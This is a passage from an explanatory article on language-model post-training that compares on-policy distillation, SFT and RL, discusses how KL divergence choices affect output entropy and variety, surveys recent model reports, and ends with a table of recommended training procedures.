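where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Averaged over the student's own choices, this is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Suppose the student wrote "Therefore" with a probability of 0.5. If the teacher would have written it with a probability of 0.05, the advantage is −2.30, and if the teacher's probability is 0.8, it is +0.47. The developer needs no reward model, but does need the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens. A teacher that returns only text won't do.

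On-policy distillation takes little compute once a good teacher exists. Thinking Machines cites Alibaba's Qwen3 report, in which 17,920 GPU hours of RL raised a model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines used the method to raise a model's score from 60 to 70 per cent. It estimated that the same gain from more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the developer had to generate the examples. It extrapolated the SFT figure from 400,000 prompts to two million.

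In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL and then distilled it back into the base model it came from. The student caught up with the teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than RL had taken. Distillation was fast because RL had already done the searching. A developer can't use distillation to get a kind of essay that no model yet writes.

On-policy distillation can also repair damage from SFT. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83, and the company score rose further to 41.

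### Which complaints on-policy distillation answers

Of the four claims against synthetic examples, on-policy distillation best answers the one about coherence, because the student trains on its own mistakes. But the method Thinking Machines describes scores each token only on the text before it. If a student changes Clara's name to Karen, the teacher will probably penalise the change but accept every later "Karen" as consistent with the text. Thinking Machines gives a similar example, in which a student treated a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to the wrong final answer but not the answer itself, which followed from them.

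On-policy distillation only partly solves the problem of formulaic style. The teacher grades only what the student writes, so the student is less likely to pick up phrases it would never have used. But if the student sometimes writes "a testament to" and the teacher assigns the phrase high probability, training makes it more common. Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a high score always means text to which the teacher assigns high probability, but such text can include the teacher's mannerisms.

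The teacher's quality still limits the student, since the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher. A developer can add a reward for whole answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did, which in principle lets the student surpass the teacher.

Students may also match their teachers only on familiar tasks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled mathematics teachers into Qwen3-8B. The students reached about 97 per cent of their teachers' scores on benchmarks close to the training data, but on harder ones they fell 8.6 points below their own starting model. The teachers, trained by RL on the same narrow data, had lost 11.4 points. With the stronger Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the loss shrank to 3.0 points, and a better teacher together with broader data removed it. It is therefore worth testing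 a writing model on genres that its training prompts didn't cover.

### When variety matters

On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL as its loss, which can let a student drop part of its teacher's range. When Agarwal and colleagues moved from forward to reverse KL, their students' summaries became less varied. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that reverse KL failed to pass on the teacher's range at the points where several continuations were plausible under the teacher, which are the points that give stories their variety.

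Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, separated the effect of the divergence from that of the text's source. They trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics with forward or reverse KL, and on its own text or the teacher's. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model had written the text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the divergence had two to three times as large an effect. A developer who wants higher entropy can therefore keep the student's own text and switch to forward KL. However, entropy measures only uncertainty about the next token, so a model with high entropy may still produce the same story each time in different words.

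They also prove that, when training with forward KL has converged,

$$\bar H(\pi_\theta) = \bar H(\pi_T) + \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where the bars stand for averages over the training data. The student ends up less certain than its teacher, by exactly the amount that it has failed to learn. SFT is a case of this, with the source of the examples as the teacher. In OLMo 2 models, entropy matched the SFT loss closely, as the formula predicts. It still fell during fine-tuning, which Zucchet and Linderman attribute to how predictable the examples were. That puts much of the blame for narrowing on the data and less on the loss.

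Self-distillation is a risky choice for a developer who wants variety. In this method, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher gets extra information, such as a correct answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) tested self-distillation in a toy problem with two equally good kinds of answer. The student settled on the kind it already slightly preferred, because that kind was more often used as the demonstration, and no KL penalty prevented this. GRPO kept both kinds with any KL penalty above zero.

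None of this matters much for tasks with one right answer, such as extracting a date from a contract.

### What developers do now

Recent model reports usually describe training with both examples and rewards. Olmo 3's main models were trained with SFT, then DPO, then RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer pattern, in which DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with SFT and then GRPO, and merged them into one student by on-policy distillation. This distillation replaced an earlier stage of RL on mixed tasks. Its loss compares the student's predictions with the specialists' over the whole vocabulary at each position, because estimates from only the token the student wrote were noisy and often made training unstable.

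For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with rubrics. The model being trained also acts as the judge, and its judging is trained with RL. According to DeepSeek's report, this gives robust scores with few human labels. Because the same model writes and judges, both roles share the same preferences, which is a reason to keep an outside judge for monitoring.

Other developers have adopted the same outline:

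- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists SFT, RL across several domains, training of twelve specialists and on-policy distillation.
- *Motif 3* (2026) starts the student from a general SFT model and uses seven specialist teachers. Its developers turned off all task rewards during distillation and, unlike DeepSeek, used the teacher's probability only for the token that the student wrote.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes only two experts, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment. Each had a short SFT phase to learn formats, followed by RL.

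*Limite 1B* (2026), from the same month, instead trained a small model by first distilling a teacher's solutions, using the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, and then alternating RL with short rounds of SFT. RL eventually became unstable at the high learning rate. To keep both the new skills from SFT and what the model had learned through RL, the developers averaged its parameters from before and after SFT.

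RL can also use synthetic data, since a model can write the prompts. In *LONGZERO*, the model first invents a question, its answer and the supporting facts, then expands the facts into eight long documents. The answer is therefore fixed before the model handles any long text. GRPO on these tasks and on a retrieval exercise raised one Qwen3 model's average on five long-document benchmarks from 54.7 to 57.4. Training on questions that a teacher model had written about existing documents raised it to 56.0. The gains for a second model were about one point or less. Neither model was trained to copy synthetic answers in this experiment, so the usual complaint about imitation doesn't apply, but a narrow set of invented prompts could still limit what a model practises.

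### Choosing a procedure

The recommendations below are best supported for mathematics and code, where most of the experiments took place. For prose, they rest on fewer studies and, in places, on analogy. In every case, the developer should compare the trained model with the starting model on prompts outside the training set.

| Situation | Recommended procedure |
|---|---|
| A program can check answers, and the model sometimes succeeds | Use RL directly, on prompts that the model gets right only some of the time |
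| A program can check answers, but the model almost never succeeds | Do a short round of SFT on worked solutions with varied prompts, choose the checkpoint by Pass@64, then use RL |
| Prose with a scorer that passes the spoiled-copy test | Do brief SFT on varied examples, then RL with a pairwise judge or a rubric, and stop when an outside score falls |
| The same, and variety matters a great deal | Add a KL penalty, and measure the range of answers to repeated prompts after each stage |
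| No reliable scorer, but a strong teacher whose probabilities are available | Do SFT until the student writes usable text, then on-policy distillation, with forward KL if variety matters |
| No reliable scorer, and only the teacher's text is available | Use SFT on answers from several teachers and checked human texts, with a loss such as GEM or TOFU if answers become alike |
| Routine text with one acceptable form, and a small budget | Use SFT alone, with varied wording in the requests |
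| The model must learn new documents without losing its manners | Do SFT on the documents mixed with chat data, then on-policy distillation from the earlier version |
| One model needs several specialised skills | Train a specialist for each with SFT and RL, merge them by on-policy distillation, and test tasks that combine the skills |
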